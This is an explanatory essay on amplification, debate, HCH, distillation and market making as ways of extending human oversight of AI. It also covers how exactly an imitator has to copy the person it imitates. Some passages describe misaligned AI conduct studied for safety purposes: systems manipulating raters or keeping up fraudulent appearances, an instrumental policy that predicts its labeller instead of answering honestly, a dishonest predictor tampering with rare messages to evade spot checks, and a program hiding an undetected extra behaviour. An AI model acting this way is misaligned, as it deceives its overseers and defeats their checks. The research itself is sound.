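# Explicit human models and implicit decision procedures in amplification and debate

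## Amplification, debate and the human judgment they extend

Amplification and debate are two methods for training AI systems on questions whose answers no person could find, or even check, without help. In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into smaller pieces and gives each piece to one of many copies of an AI assistant. The assistant then learns from the answers that the person and the copies produce together. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which has won. Two 2018 papers from the AI company OpenAI set out the methods: *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, and *AI safety via debate*, by Irving, Christiano and Amodei.

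Amplification and debate both take human judgment as their standard, but they leave open how a system obtains it. People are slow and expensive, so most versions eventually replace the person with a substitute. This may be a program that predicts the person, or a model that grades answers roughly as the person would. There may also be no separate substitute, only a system whose training reinforced behavior because people approved of the results. The choice affects the system's cost and whether its answers still reflect what people value.

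### Why human feedback runs short

A machine learning system needs a training signal, which is a measure of how well it did. In Go, a program can compute that signal from the rules, but no program can compute how well a car was driven, so people supply the signal by demonstrating the task or judging attempts at it. Christiano and colleagues address tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy. One person can't do such a task or take in enough information to judge how a machine did it. The policy's results might show how well the machine did after some years, but that is too slow for training.

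The usual stopgap is a proxy, an easily measured quantity that tends to correlate with what people want. One example is using user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system that strongly optimizes satisfaction scores may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Suppose an engineering firm has written a three-hundred-page report which concludes that an old dam can safely stand for another thirty years, and a town official has to decide whether the report supports that conclusion. It does not, because the flood estimate relies on rainfall records that stop in 1990, and a table in the appendix shows that the two wettest years came later. The official has one afternoon and no training in hydrology. If an AI system tells her that the report is sound and adds a page of fluent reasons, she may well rate the answer highly, and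 training on such ratings teaches a system to write fluent reasons.

But she could compare two dates. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) similarly contrasts comparing two entries in a schedule, which is easy, with verifying a long proof in one pass, which may take more attention, knowledge or time than a reviewer has. Amplification and debate both try to break the large check into small ones.

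### Amplification, distillation and HCH

Amplification keeps a human in charge and gives her AI assistants. Christiano and colleagues write H for the human, X for the assistant and Amplify^H(X) for the two working together. H receives a question and asks copies of X subquestions one at a time, reading each reply before asking the next. After a fixed number of rounds, H writes an answer.

The official might first ask whether the inspection covered the whole wall of the dam. A copy of the assistant reads the inspection chapter and replies that it did. She then asks whether the flood estimate uses all the rainfall records in the appendix. Another copy replies that the estimate stops at 1990 and leaves out the two wettest years. She has read almost none of the report, but she judges that it does not support its conclusion.

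The assistant learned to answer the rainfall question from an earlier round, in which a person faced that question alone and split it into two smaller ones: which years does the estimate cover, and which years does the table list? The person could answer each by looking at a single page.

The next step is distillation, which Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes as training fast systems to predict increasingly amplified human judgments. The designers collect pairs of questions and answers from the slow team and train X to produce the answer directly from the question. The official then works with the improved X on harder questions, and the loop starts again. With X_n for the assistant after n rounds, the aim of each round is

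X_{n+1} ≈ Amplify^H(X_n).

At first X gives random replies, so the team is no better than the official alone. X then copies the simple answers she can give unaided, and those help her with slightly harder questions. This loop is called iterated amplification. In *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, Harth (2020) explains that each distillation loses a little competence and each amplification gains some, and that the scheme works only if the gain outweighs the loss.

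The loop approximates an ideal called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans consulting HCH". In HCH, the official answers questions with help from perfect imitations of herself, each with the same help, and so on without end. No trained model can fully match this. Harth points out that an HCH tree could play perfect chess by working through every possible game, whereas a distilled model has to answer quickly and can only be as good as the shortcuts it has learned.

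The scheme also assumes that people can break hard questions into easier ones whose answers settle the original. Christiano and colleagues did not test that assumption in their 2018 experiments, because they used a hand-written algorithm in place of H. The loop learned all five of their toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. This shows that the loop can be stable when good decompositions are available.

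### Debate

In the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues describe, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks as the winner the agent that gave the most true and useful information.

In the dam example, one debater defends the report, and the other, the critic, claims that its conclusion does not follow. The critic first points to the missing rainfall records. The defender replies that page 141 corrects for them. The critic then shows the judge the official page 141, where the correction covers only snowmelt, and the judge rules for the critic. When a document is too long for the judge to read, as here, the debaters may reveal parts of it, provided they cannot forge them.

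A judge can settle a dispute about three hundred pages by reading one page because the debaters have chosen it. If the report had been sound, every line of attack should have ended at a page that supported the defender. This works only if the debaters stay on the disputed step, so Harth has the judge rule against a debater who changes the subject and decide the whole debate by who was right on the last disputed point.

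All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat the claim as empirical, to be tested for each kind of question and judge. In their own experiment on handwritten digits, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a lying debater took turns revealing pixels, and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. As in the amplification experiments, no human took part.

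The two schemes are likely to fail in different places. Amplification may miss the flaw if the official never thinks to ask about rainfall records, while debate includes a critic who is rewarded in training for finding it. Irving and colleagues count this as an advantage of debate, but add that amplification could gain it too by training the questioner as an adversary. Debate is weaker when no single step is wrong but many small doubts add up, because each debate follows one line of argument.

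### Four places where human judgment can enter

The definitions of amplification and debate both mention a human, which raises the question of whether the machine must contain a model of one. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the amplification step as a human answering a question with access to a model, but notes in a footnote that this does not require an actual human in practice. Something still has to do the human's part, and there are four candidates.

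The simplest is a real person. The official sits down and asks the subquestions or reads the debate.

An explicit human model is a component that the system queries and whose stated purpose is to predict what a particular person would say. Christiano and colleagues include one, H′, in their design. They record every subquestion and final answer that H produces, train H′ to predict them, and use H′ in place of H to generate training data for X. H′ needs regular updates because X's replies change as X improves, and H would react to them differently. *implementing our considered judgment* sketches a similar arrangement in which the real person helps with 1% of questions and a predictor helps with the rest.

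A learned judge has the narrower job of taking in an answer or a finished debate and giving a verdict. Irving and colleagues expect such models to judge most debates, since human time is scarce, and to need less data than the debaters because judging should be easier than debating. The same idea appears outside debate in Leike, Krueger and colleagues' *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, where a model learns a reward function from interaction with the user and an agent then optimises that reward. A judge trained on one person's verdicts does predict that person in a small way, but not every learned judge is trained this way. The digit classifier learned from correctly labelled pictures, and designers can also prompt a general-purpose language model to give verdicts.

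The remaining candidate is an implicit decision procedure, or a policy shaped by approval. Designers or a training process select such a policy because people approve of its choices, but it runs without predicting what anyone would think or do. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes both explicit prediction and this alternative. It first describes an agent that predicts explicitly, estimating how highly an overseer would rate each action after thinking at length and then taking the action with the highest estimate. It later observes that low-level steps cannot work this way, because estimating the overseer's rating itself takes many low-level steps. Those steps have to follow heuristics, which can be selected because the overseer approves of them without involving any reasoning about approval.

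| Source of judgment | What happens when the dam question arrives |
|---|---|
| Real person | The official asks subquestions or reads the debate, and decides. |
| Explicit human model | A predictor takes the question and the replies so far, and computes which subquestion she would ask next and, at the end, which answer she would give. |
| Learned judge | A model reads the finished debate, or a proposed answer, and computes a verdict. It does not reproduce the way she would have got there. |
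| Policy shaped by approval | The system compares the years behind the flood estimate with the years in the appendix, finds the gap and answers "no". No step refers to her. |

One system can use several of these at different times. The official may judge a few hundred debates, a learned judge that imitates her may judge the next million, and the system the town finally uses may contain neither. Irving and colleagues note that after training, the agents need only state their answers. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes the hoped-for end product of amplification as a system that runs without human help.

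### A difference of degree

"Explicit" and "implicit" describe a system's design, which does not determine what its network learns. A network trained only on approval may learn to model the approver because doing so earns the most approval. It may then answer by predicting its labeller (the instrumental policy) instead of answering honestly from its own knowledge, as its designers hoped (the intended policy). *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay that urges caution about AI designs that model people, suggests that advanced systems could develop human models "by default", and that training on human text and video makes this much more likely than training in a computer-generated virtual world. The argument seems plausible to me, but the essay offers no measurements to support it.

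The opposite mismatch also occurs. In the toy experiments, H′ was an explicit human model by design, but the H it predicted was a short algorithm, so H′ contained no knowledge of people. The distilled assistant is an intermediate case. It trains on answers from a human-led team, but Christiano and colleagues expect it to learn a different procedure from the team's, perhaps one that handles the problem as a whole instead of breaking it into parts.

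### Cost and fidelity

Two tests apply to each of the four sources of judgment. The first is how much computation and human time it requires. The toy experiments give a rough idea of how much human time a predictor can save. Learning the tasks from correct answers took tens of millions of examples, too many for an expert to write. Amplification with H′ needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, depending on the task, and about twice the computation per question. Christiano and colleagues warn that realistic tasks will need far more calls, because a person is much harder to predict than a short algorithm.

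The other test is fidelity, meaning whether the answers still follow the person's considered values. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) takes human values to be roughly whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". Similarly, a person's considered judgment is the answer she would give after long thought with good help, and *implementing our considered judgment* defines this precisely as a fixed point, a set of answers that further reflection leaves unchanged. *Thoughts on Human Models* distinguishes what people want on reflection from the procedures used in its place, such as approval, and counts human models among those procedures.

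Accurate prediction therefore does not guarantee fidelity. Suppose the official already believes that the dam is safe and approves the report without scrutiny. A perfect predictor of her would also approve it. A cruder rule that only compares dates would catch the flaw and give the answer she would endorse after a week with a hydrologist. A real person's judgment is also an unreliable benchmark. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion, and do not settle whether people are good enough judges for debate to work.

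Fidelity is also much harder to measure than calls and computation, which anyone can count. Anyone can also compare a learned judge with a human one by showing both the same debate, but this only measures agreement with the verdict the human gave at the time, and nobody has a record of the verdict she would have reached on reflection.

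## Predicting the human's answers explicitly

A designer can still define exactly what a person would conclude on reflection, and then try to build a machine that predicts it. Paul Christiano tries this in *implementing our considered judgment*, which contains the plainest example of an explicit human model. He imagines a function J that returns the right answer to any question. A machine with J could compute J("What should the machine do?") and act on the answer. Christiano has to define "the right answer" before he can build J from a prediction algorithm.

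### Considered judgment as a fixed point

The definition involves one person and one computer, which stores a question Q as a file of at most one gigabyte. The person has a few days to answer. She can reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends, and she can call J on any other question and get an answer at once. She then writes her answer to a new file. Christiano writes R[Q, J] for that answer, because it depends on both the question and J, and R[J] for the function that maps each question to her answer.

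Suppose the town official asks J whether the dam report supports its conclusion. J wrongly answers "yes", but it correctly lists the years that the flood estimate covers and the years in the appendix. Given a few days, she asks J for both lists, notices the missing years and writes "no", so R[J] corrects J. If J then changes its answer to "no", she will go through the same steps and confirm it.

J reflects her considered judgment when J = R[J], which makes J a fixed point of the map from J to R[J]. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, as long as J's answers can be partly random.

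Considered judgment in this sense includes answers that no one could work out in a few days. To learn whether White can win at chess, the person asks J about the position after each possible white move. She can judge a finished game herself. If J is right about positions one move from the end, her answers are right about positions two moves from the end, and so on back to the opening. The same method works for any computation that fits into a gigabyte, since she can carry out one step and ask J for the result of the rest.

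A fixed point can also be terrible. Christiano's example is a virus V, an answer that leads anyone who reads it to reply V to whatever question they are working on. If J always returned V, the human would too, and J = R[J] would hold. He thinks this extreme case is unlikely, because the human can answer some questions without consulting J. Milder versions become more plausible when she searches through huge numbers of possible answers, or when questions depend on one another in a circle.

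HCH has the same weakness. Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) told a reader in *Humans Consulting HCH* that circular questions leave HCH with a whole class of solutions, and that designers would have to do some work to rule out a bad one. A partial remedy is to allow only subquestions simpler than the question they help answer. Another reader suggested that each person pass down the whole chain of questions so far, so that the recipient can spot a loop.

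Christiano also asks whether the definition works for everyone. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, because the child would not know what to ask. An adult knows to ask "How should I approach this question?" and has time to use the reply. Christiano thinks adults have a good chance of being past the threshold where this process works, and that even if they are not, their considered judgment is probably much wiser than they are. He gives no way to test the threshold, and the chess example shows only that the threshold exists for questions with clear rules.

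### Building J from a predictor

Christiano assumes a function, Predict, that takes a sequence of observations and predicts the next one very well, even when its own behavior affects what comes next. The program keeps a log L of past questions, each followed by the person's answer. It defines J(Q) as Predict(L + Q), the prediction of what follows when Q is added to the end of the log.

For 99% of the questions that users ask, one call to Predict is the whole computation. With the remaining 1% probability, the program also runs a training session:

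1. It computes J(Q₀), the answer to the user's question Q₀.
2. It generates a random training question Q.
3. The real person spends a few days answering Q and calls J whenever she likes. Each call to J runs Predict once.
4. The program adds Q and her answer, R[Q, J], to the log.

In the log, R[Q, J] always follows Q. A perfect predictor that reads Q will therefore return R[Q, J], which means J(Q) = R[Q, J] and J is a fixed point. Each call to J within a session requires only one prediction, so the program never has to expand a tree of people consulting people.

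The person works only on training questions, never the user's own, so users don't wait days for a reply. Still, 1% can be a lot of work. If a service answered a thousand questions a day, it would start about ten sessions a day, and if each took three days, thirty copies of the official would have to be working at any time. Christiano mentions that similar tricks could reduce the load further.

This version has a more serious problem in step 2. A random file is almost always gibberish. Suppose one random question in 100,000 makes sense, and a predictor always answers "this is meaningless". It would be right 99.999% of the time but useless on every question anybody would want to ask. More training of the same kind barely helps, because meaningful questions almost never appear in the log.

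Random questions would also confuse the person. If she flips 100,000 coins and they happen to spell out a sensible question about scientific method, she may reasonably suspect that something odd is going on and answer differently. Since this almost never happens, nobody can observe how she would respond.

Christiano's repair is to teach the predictor which questions J receives and to draw the training questions from there. The program now marks its log entries. After a 0 it records a question with its answer, and after a 1 it records a question alone. J(Q) becomes Predict(L + [0] + Q), while Predict(L + [1]) produces a new question of the sort that usually follows a 1. The training session changes accordingly:

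1. The program computes J(Q₀), as before.
2. It samples the training question Q from Predict(L + [1]).
3. The person answers Q with J's help, which gives R[Q, J].
4. The program picks a random question Q* from those that J answered in steps 1 and 3. It then flips a fair coin. On heads it adds 0, Q and her answer to the log, and on tails it adds 1 and Q*.

The entries that follow a 1 are therefore questions that J really had to answer, whether a user asked them or the person did while working on something else. If Predict learns this distribution well, the training questions come from it too. In the dam case, the log would contain many questions such as "Which years does the flood estimate cover?", and the official would spend her sessions on similar ones.

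The repair matches how often questions occur but doesn't account for how much they matter, so a predictor can still do badly on a rare and important question with little effect on its overall accuracy. Christiano also says that a realistic predictor would require more modest ambitions and "many new ideas".

### Predicting HCH and running HCH on a predictor

Two designs with similar descriptions make very different demands on a predictor P. In one, P predicts the output of HCH, the endless tree of real people. The other, HCHᴾ, replaces the human with P throughout. paulfchristiano defines HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. He expects its predictions to be worse than a direct prediction of HCH, but HCHᴾ is much easier to build.

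The difference is in the training data. A designer can give the official access to the current HCHᴾ, ask her a question and record her reply, and P can learn from that record. Nobody can run HCH, so nobody can record its answers or mark a prediction of them as wrong. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* makes this argument about ratings, saying that designers can't give feedback on scores assigned by HCH, so conventional training can't produce a system that maximises them.

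In a comment under paulfchristiano's post, Harth builds HCHᴾ in stages. P first learns to predict the person working alone, and at each later stage it learns to predict the level below. Each stage needs its own training run. HCHᴾ is the limit of this sequence, which no finite number of runs reaches, so in practice a designer would stop after some number of stages.

A predictor might still try to infer HCH's answers from what it has learned about one person. *predicting hch using expert advice* explains why this fails even if the predictions of single answers are good. It assumes K candidate predictors, one of which is correct. For each new question, a learning algorithm either gives an answer distribution within ε of the correct predictor's or, when it can't, asks the real person. The number of questions the person has to answer grows roughly as K/ε². With a thousand candidates and an ε of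 0.1, that is on the order of 100,000 questions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Now suppose that the person would answer 1 to one of two questions and 0 to the other, but the AI doesn't know which. Its best prediction for each question is a 50% chance of either answer. The real answers always add up to 1, but if the AI samples the two predicted answers separately, they add up to 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time. The sum is therefore wrong half the time, even though each prediction is as good as the evidence allows.

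A better predictor would track how the person's answers are correlated. But a candidate with false beliefs about these correlations can make the same prediction as the correct one on every individual question, so no single-question test exposes it. Tests with several questions require more answers from the person, and they don't help much with a tree of thousands of answers. The post gives up on predicting large computations made of calls to the real person, and reports that Christiano is also pessimistic about it.

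Running the computation on the predicted person is still useful. The post describes the result as a collaboration among clones whose personalities vary slightly because the AI samples each one from its uncertain model of her. Two clones may name different favorite colors and still be able to check a report together. Mistakes can spread through a large collaboration, so the post suggests sampling several answers to a question and taking a majority vote.

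The argument about correlations seems sound to me, because it needs only the two-question example. The bound of ε is less secure. A later note on the post calls that part "pretty sketchy", because it requires predictors to make perfect use of their evidence, which no system with limited computing power can do.

HCHᴾ can't be more capable than P, and paulfchristiano doubts it would even match P. He also says that a cautious person who refuses to act on advice she can't check makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect her interests.

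### A market in place of the predictor

In another variant of HCH, a prediction market replaces P, and traders bet on what a human will say after consulting the same market. *AI safety via market making* turns a related idea into a training method with two models, a market maker and a trader.

For a yes-or-no question, the market maker states the probability that the person will answer "yes" after seeing all the arguments. The trader then writes an argument meant to move her as far as possible from that forecast. The market maker reads the argument and makes a new forecast, and the cycle repeats until the forecasts stop changing. Training rewards the market maker for predicting the person's final view. The designers then discard the trader and use only the market maker.

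The trader looks for arguments that would change the human's mind because she can profit from them. Let p be the current price of a one-dollar bet on "yes", and let q be the probability of "yes" once the human has heard a new argument. If q is above p, a dollar spent on "yes" has an expected profit of (q − p)/p. If q is below p, a dollar spent on "no" has an expected profit of (p − q)/(1 − p). At a price of 0.80, the expected profit per dollar is 12.5 cents if the argument raises the probability to 0.90, and two dollars if it lowers the probability to 0.40. When the price is stable, the trader has no argument left that would move it.

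The stable price is a fixed point of persuasion, which may differ from the truth. The post admits that a false argument might persuade the person more than a true one, and proposes letting the trader cross-examine earlier versions of itself to expose lies. It also calls for training that rewards each argument separately, because a trader that plans ahead could otherwise release its information in tiny pieces and profit from each.

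A reply to the post questions how much the person can learn this way. Suppose she needs the sum of 1,024 numbers, and each argument may cover only two numbers and their sum. In a debate, the opponents can repeatedly halve the list, following the disputed subtotal, and reach a single addition in about ten steps. A market maker has to predict what she will conclude from the arguments alone, without trusting their source, so she would need about a thousand of them.

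The closest experiment, by Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) in *From Competition to Coordination*, involved no human. One language model played both market maker and trader for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the last three forecasts were within 0.2 of each other. The researchers scored the final answers against the labels in datasets on facts, common sense and ethics. For Qwen 8B, a mid-sized model, the final answers were 11 to 18 percent more accurate than the first ones. For GPT-OSS-20B, they were less accurate on four of the five datasets.

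These scores measure whether a model improves its answers after receiving objections. The market maker had no person to predict, and some of the gain might come from giving the model several more attempts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a market could replace the official's judgment.

### The 2018 experiment and its human predictor

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues built a working system that used H′, a model trained to predict the expert. H′ only has to choose the expert's next subquestion and, once X has replied, combine the replies into an answer, whereas Predict has to answer the whole question as the person would after several days.

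Because H′ learns from H's recorded decisions and then makes decisions in H's place, a modest number of expert decisions can produce millions of training examples for X. Recording H's decisions, training both models and producing new examples all happen at the same time.

The team's permutation task shows how the roles work together. A permutation σ rearranges 64 items, and the question asks where an item x ends up after σ acts on it k times. For k = 13, H asks X where x goes after six steps and gets y. H then asks where y goes after six more steps and gets z. Finally, H looks up where σ sends z. H sees only these replies and the one entry it looks up, while X can read the whole permutation.

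H can handle two or three steps with lookups alone, so X learns those cases first. With X's help, H can then manage four to seven steps, and the range roughly doubles each time until it reaches 63. X may also find a shortcut that H can't use, because H doesn't see the full permutation.

The program consulted the hand-written algorithm that played H a different number of times for each task:

| Task | Question that X learns to answer | Calls to the expert H |
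|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of this variable, given a chain of definitions? | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where does this item end up after k steps? | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern? | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point in a network to another? | 24,000 |

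At five minutes per call, 24,000 calls would take a person 2,000 hours, or about one working year. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, and twenty million would take more than 800 working years at the same pace.

The extra computation went into producing the training answers. For each answer, the program ran X and H′ three to ten times each, then trained X on that answer about ten times. Producing the answers therefore took about as much computation as learning from them.

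The predictor's training questions mattered here too. X needs practice on every subquestion H might ask, as well as on the questions users care about. Christiano and colleagues chose their question distributions by hand so that each subquestion came up reasonably often. In realistic settings, they leave this choice to the designer. The earlier repair with sampled questions would automate the choice, but they did not test that repair.

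The experiment shows that a program can learn an expert's way of splitting up problems from thousands of examples, and that this can be enough to train a much stronger model. But the experiment did not test H′ on a person who gets tired, changes her mind or asks a vague question.

### Later uses of the method

Later projects kept the decomposition but dropped the predictor that chooses subquestions. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes its method as an instance of iterated amplification. Models summarise short passages, then summarise those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. The project fixes this structure in advance and begins training with the smallest pieces. People still judge the summaries, but at the higher levels they save time by reading summaries from models trained on the lower levels. The project applied the approach to a difficult real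 task, though the subquestions in that task hardly vary from book to book.

In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), human programmers decide how to split up the task. They write a procedure that calls language models, look for the step that went wrong and revise it. One procedure, developed on questions about how participants moved through clinical studies, also did better than the others tested on a different set of questions about research papers, scoring 69% on a sample. The paper describes nearly all decompositions up to then as "fairly simple", even those that made hundreds of model calls.

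*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026) still lists iterated amplification among the proposed methods for extending human oversight. It warns that some tasks don't divide cleanly and that a subtask can lose the context it needs. In the flood estimate, for example, a helper who sees only the list of rainfall years has no reason to think that any are missing.

None of these projects tests the complete 2018 design with a real person in place of H. Experiments have yet to show whether a model can learn to ask the subquestions a human expert would ask when it is unclear how best to split the problem.

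### What the tree costs and what distillation saves

Suppose a question tree has ten levels, and each person above the last level asks two subquestions. The top level has one person, the next has two, and the last has 512, so settling a single question requires 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 answers.

Distillation builds the same tree from the bottom. After one round, X₁ imitates a person working alone. X₂ imitates a person who has consulted X₁ twice, so it stands in for three people, and X₃ stands in for seven. If each model copies its target exactly, X₁₀ stands in for all 1,023 people and answers with a single model call.

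| Way of answering one question | Human answers | Model calls | Work beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of real people | 1,023 | 0 | None |
| Tree run on a predictor of the person | 0 | 1,023 | Training the predictor |
| Model distilled over ten rounds | 0 | 1 | Ten rounds of training, with people or a predictor supplying the answers |

Training a distilled model saves human time only if the model answers enough questions. If training took 24,000 expert calls, the highest count in the 2018 experiment, the model would use less human time than the tree once it had answered 24 questions. A harder task would raise that number, but a system that answers millions of questions could still reach it easily.

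Larger trees would take too long to run with real people, so the human's answers have to be predicted. A reader of paulfchristiano's post asked what a ten-level tree could achieve if each person had one day and could ask ten subquestions. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion working days, or three million years. Christiano guessed that it could go from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if questions could include pointers to other material, but added that most people are less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

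Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, takes the argument much further with a binary tree of depth 99, which contains about 10³⁰ people. If distillation were perfect, 99 rounds would be enough to approximate the tree. He expects imperfect distillation to multiply the work by a fairly small constant, perhaps a hundred, for a total of roughly 10,000 rounds. He thinks this number is reasonable and that a tree of this size could make progress by something close to brute force.

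The factor of a hundred is a guess, and it assumes that extra training can make up for whatever each round loses. If a model can't learn part of its target, more rounds won't supply that part. This could happen because one call to a model can do only so much computation, while the tree's work doubles with each level. The final model would need shortcuts for almost all of that work, and some problems may not have any.

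Recent experiments offer some support for the idea that models can absorb a slower process. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) trains a model that writes prompts for another model. The training condenses several rounds of self-criticism into a single attempt, which reportedly performs as well as the longer loop. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) repeatedly trains a small language model on selected outputs from its earlier versions. The fifth generation scored more than twice as high as the original in every planning domain tested, and later generations could find much longer plans. The training signal came from selecting good outputs, and no person or predictor split up the problems.

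Both results concern short chains of improvement. In the 2018 permutation task, X followed the expert through five depths of questions and was slightly less accurate at each depth than the team it copied. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* proposes that the amplified team check the model during training whenever the model's training target changes. Nobody has yet shown that distillation still works after close to ninety-nine rounds, with or without such a check.

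## What exact imitation costs and what inexact imitation loses

Neither a distilled model nor a predictor of the official's answers ever copies her perfectly. In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued to Christiano that amplification has a serious problem whether the copies are exact or inexact. Eli, a reader of their exchange, summarized the argument as a dilemma. Very exact copies would take enormous computing power, and only an already superintelligent system could produce them. Less exact copies would lack either intelligence or a guarantee of safety, because they could resemble the person and still cause harm.

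Yudkowsky saw the appeal of imitation. An exact copy of a trustworthy person is as trustworthy as she is, and nobody can promise that about a system that learned to win her approval. He doubted that an inexact copy would offer much of this protection.

### The price of an exact copy

Yudkowsky argued that copying a Go player exactly is harder than beating him. A program could beat Shuusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese master, just by playing strong moves, but to be indistinguishable from him to a scholar, it would have to play his moves, including his habits and mistakes. Similarly, a person is far smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because she would need its abilities on top of her own. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI system that could pass as human in a long, strict test would probably be smarter than anyone on Earth.

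Amplification starts from copies of people. If those copies must be exact, the designers would need a superintelligent system before the first round and would have to make it safe by some other method. Meanwhile, less careful developers could build dangerous systems that don't imitate people. Christiano agreed that exact imitation is harder than matching a person's skill, and said his scheme therefore can't rely on it.

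A good but inexact copy may take much less computation. A predictor does not have to simulate the official's brain, as a weather forecast does not have to follow every molecule of air. People predict their colleagues fairly well from a rough idea of what those colleagues know and want, and a machine could learn a similar model. *Against mimicry*, an essay from Christiano's blog on AI control, adds that ordinary AI techniques can help, as when a planning algorithm helps predict which plan a person will follow. In the dam case, a predictor that compares the two lists of years will usually predict what the official says after comparing them.

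The argument is weaker for long tasks. Over two weeks of research, a person repeatedly decides which thought to pursue next. A predictor with limited computing power has to choose its own steps about as well as she does, which makes it a capable planner whose workings its designers may not understand. If it plans well but is only mediocre at inferring her goal, most of its predictions will be right, but an occasional one will be a competent plan for the wrong goal. A fairly accurate predictor might therefore be unsafe, even though a very accurate one would be safe. This is why the small subquestions of the 2018 experiment suit an approximate model better than Christiano's earlier sessions of several days do.

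Michael Cohen, another AI safety researcher, defended imitation against a related objection about the resources it requires. A critic told him that a copy must reproduce a person's quirks and stray memories, whereas an ordinary agent can model people in only as much detail as its task requires. Cohen replied that the copy only has to model people in the situations they will face. He also expected that any system capable of taking over the world would need a good model of human strategy. He granted that an agent trained for reward needs far less data than an imitator on tasks such as chess, where human psychology hardly matters. Neither side had measurements for tasks between chess and world takeover.

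### Behavior that an inexact copy may add

Suppose someone asks an AI system for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Running the program on many cubes shows that it has the wanted property X, solving them, but not that it does nothing else. In Yudkowsky's example, the program also manipulates the computer's memory to make it send out mobile phone signals. A test for X is much easier to write than a test for X without any hidden extra, Y, which Yudkowsky calls the "X-and-only-X" problem.

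An exact copy of an honest programmer avoids the problem, because she would never add the phone signals. Yudkowsky thought the safety of an inexact copy depends on how it differs from her. A copy known to differ only in being slightly less intelligent would still be fairly safe. A copy that merely passes as human in conversation offers no protection against any Y that people can't detect. A copy whose output is only close to hers by some numerical measure would also fail quickly if anything were searching for harmful outputs within the permitted distance.

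In response, Christiano proposed two other safeguards instead of defending exact imitation. One is informed oversight, in which a smarter agent examines a weaker agent's decisions and has some access to the weaker agent's internal workings. Amplification should supply the smarter agent, since the team is more capable than the model it trains. The other is a set of techniques for controlling worst-case behavior, such as searching for situations in which the model is likely to cause harm, or proving that it won't. He said that if either safeguard turned out to be impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

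He therefore accepts inexact copies that make many mistakes, as long as they don't pursue a harmful aim. Mistakes make the system less competent, and amplification would have to make up for that, but he wants a design in which a much less intelligent copy is no less safe.

Yudkowsky also argued that a system made of safe parts need not be safe. Good people could each carry out one small step of a computation without knowing what the whole computation does, and their goodness would have no effect on the result. Christiano answered that harm comes from specific optimization pressures, so designers should start with agents that have no harmful aims and combine them without introducing new pressure. He conceded that well-meaning agents can jointly carry out a harmful search, and that amplification works only if it can improve ability without such a search.

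The remaining disagreement was about how much human work checking would take. As Yudkowsky understood an earlier version of the plan, designers would train about a million predictors and call in a real person wherever their predictions differed. A dishonest predictor could tamper with as few as one message in a million, so most checks would reveal almost nothing. He estimated that 14 million samples might be necessary, each a day of someone's work, though he was unsure of his arithmetic. That comes to about 38,000 years of work. Christiano guessed that a small, fixed number of samples per bad predictor would be enough, but by then he doubted that large collections of predictors would work at all. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal and thought that even a tenfold one would be nearly fatal.

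These replies considerably weaken the case for imitation. If the copies are inexact, their safety depends on oversight and worst-case checks, which a system that copied nobody would also need.

### The robot that learns to fail

*Against mimicry* raises a different difficulty, which remains even if nothing in the system has a hidden aim. A person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials she succeeds in about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it takes ten seconds, whereas it can reproduce her failures exactly.

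A good teacher would want the robot to stack slowly. A standard way to compare two patterns of behavior, P and Q, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)),

where the sum runs over the possible behaviors a. It measures how badly Q predicts behavior that comes from P, in units called nats. If P sometimes does something that Q never does, the divergence is infinite.

The human never stacks slowly, so D(robot‖human) is infinite if the robot does so even once in a thousand trials. If the robot always fails, the divergence is 1 × ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, so always failing is the best imitation by this measure. D(human‖robot) is infinite whatever the robot does, because the human often stacks quickly and the robot cannot.

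| What the robot does | D(robot‖human) | D(human‖robot) | How often a judge who sees one trial can tell who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 3.0 nats | Infinite | 97.5% |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, fails 5% | Infinite | Infinite | 97.5% |
| Always stacks slowly | Infinite | Infinite | 100% |

The last column assumes that the human and the robot are equally likely to have acted. *Against mimicry* lists how hard the robot is to detect as one of the measures that favor constant failure. But for a judge who sees a single trial, a robot that always fails is only as hard to detect as the more useful robot in the second row.

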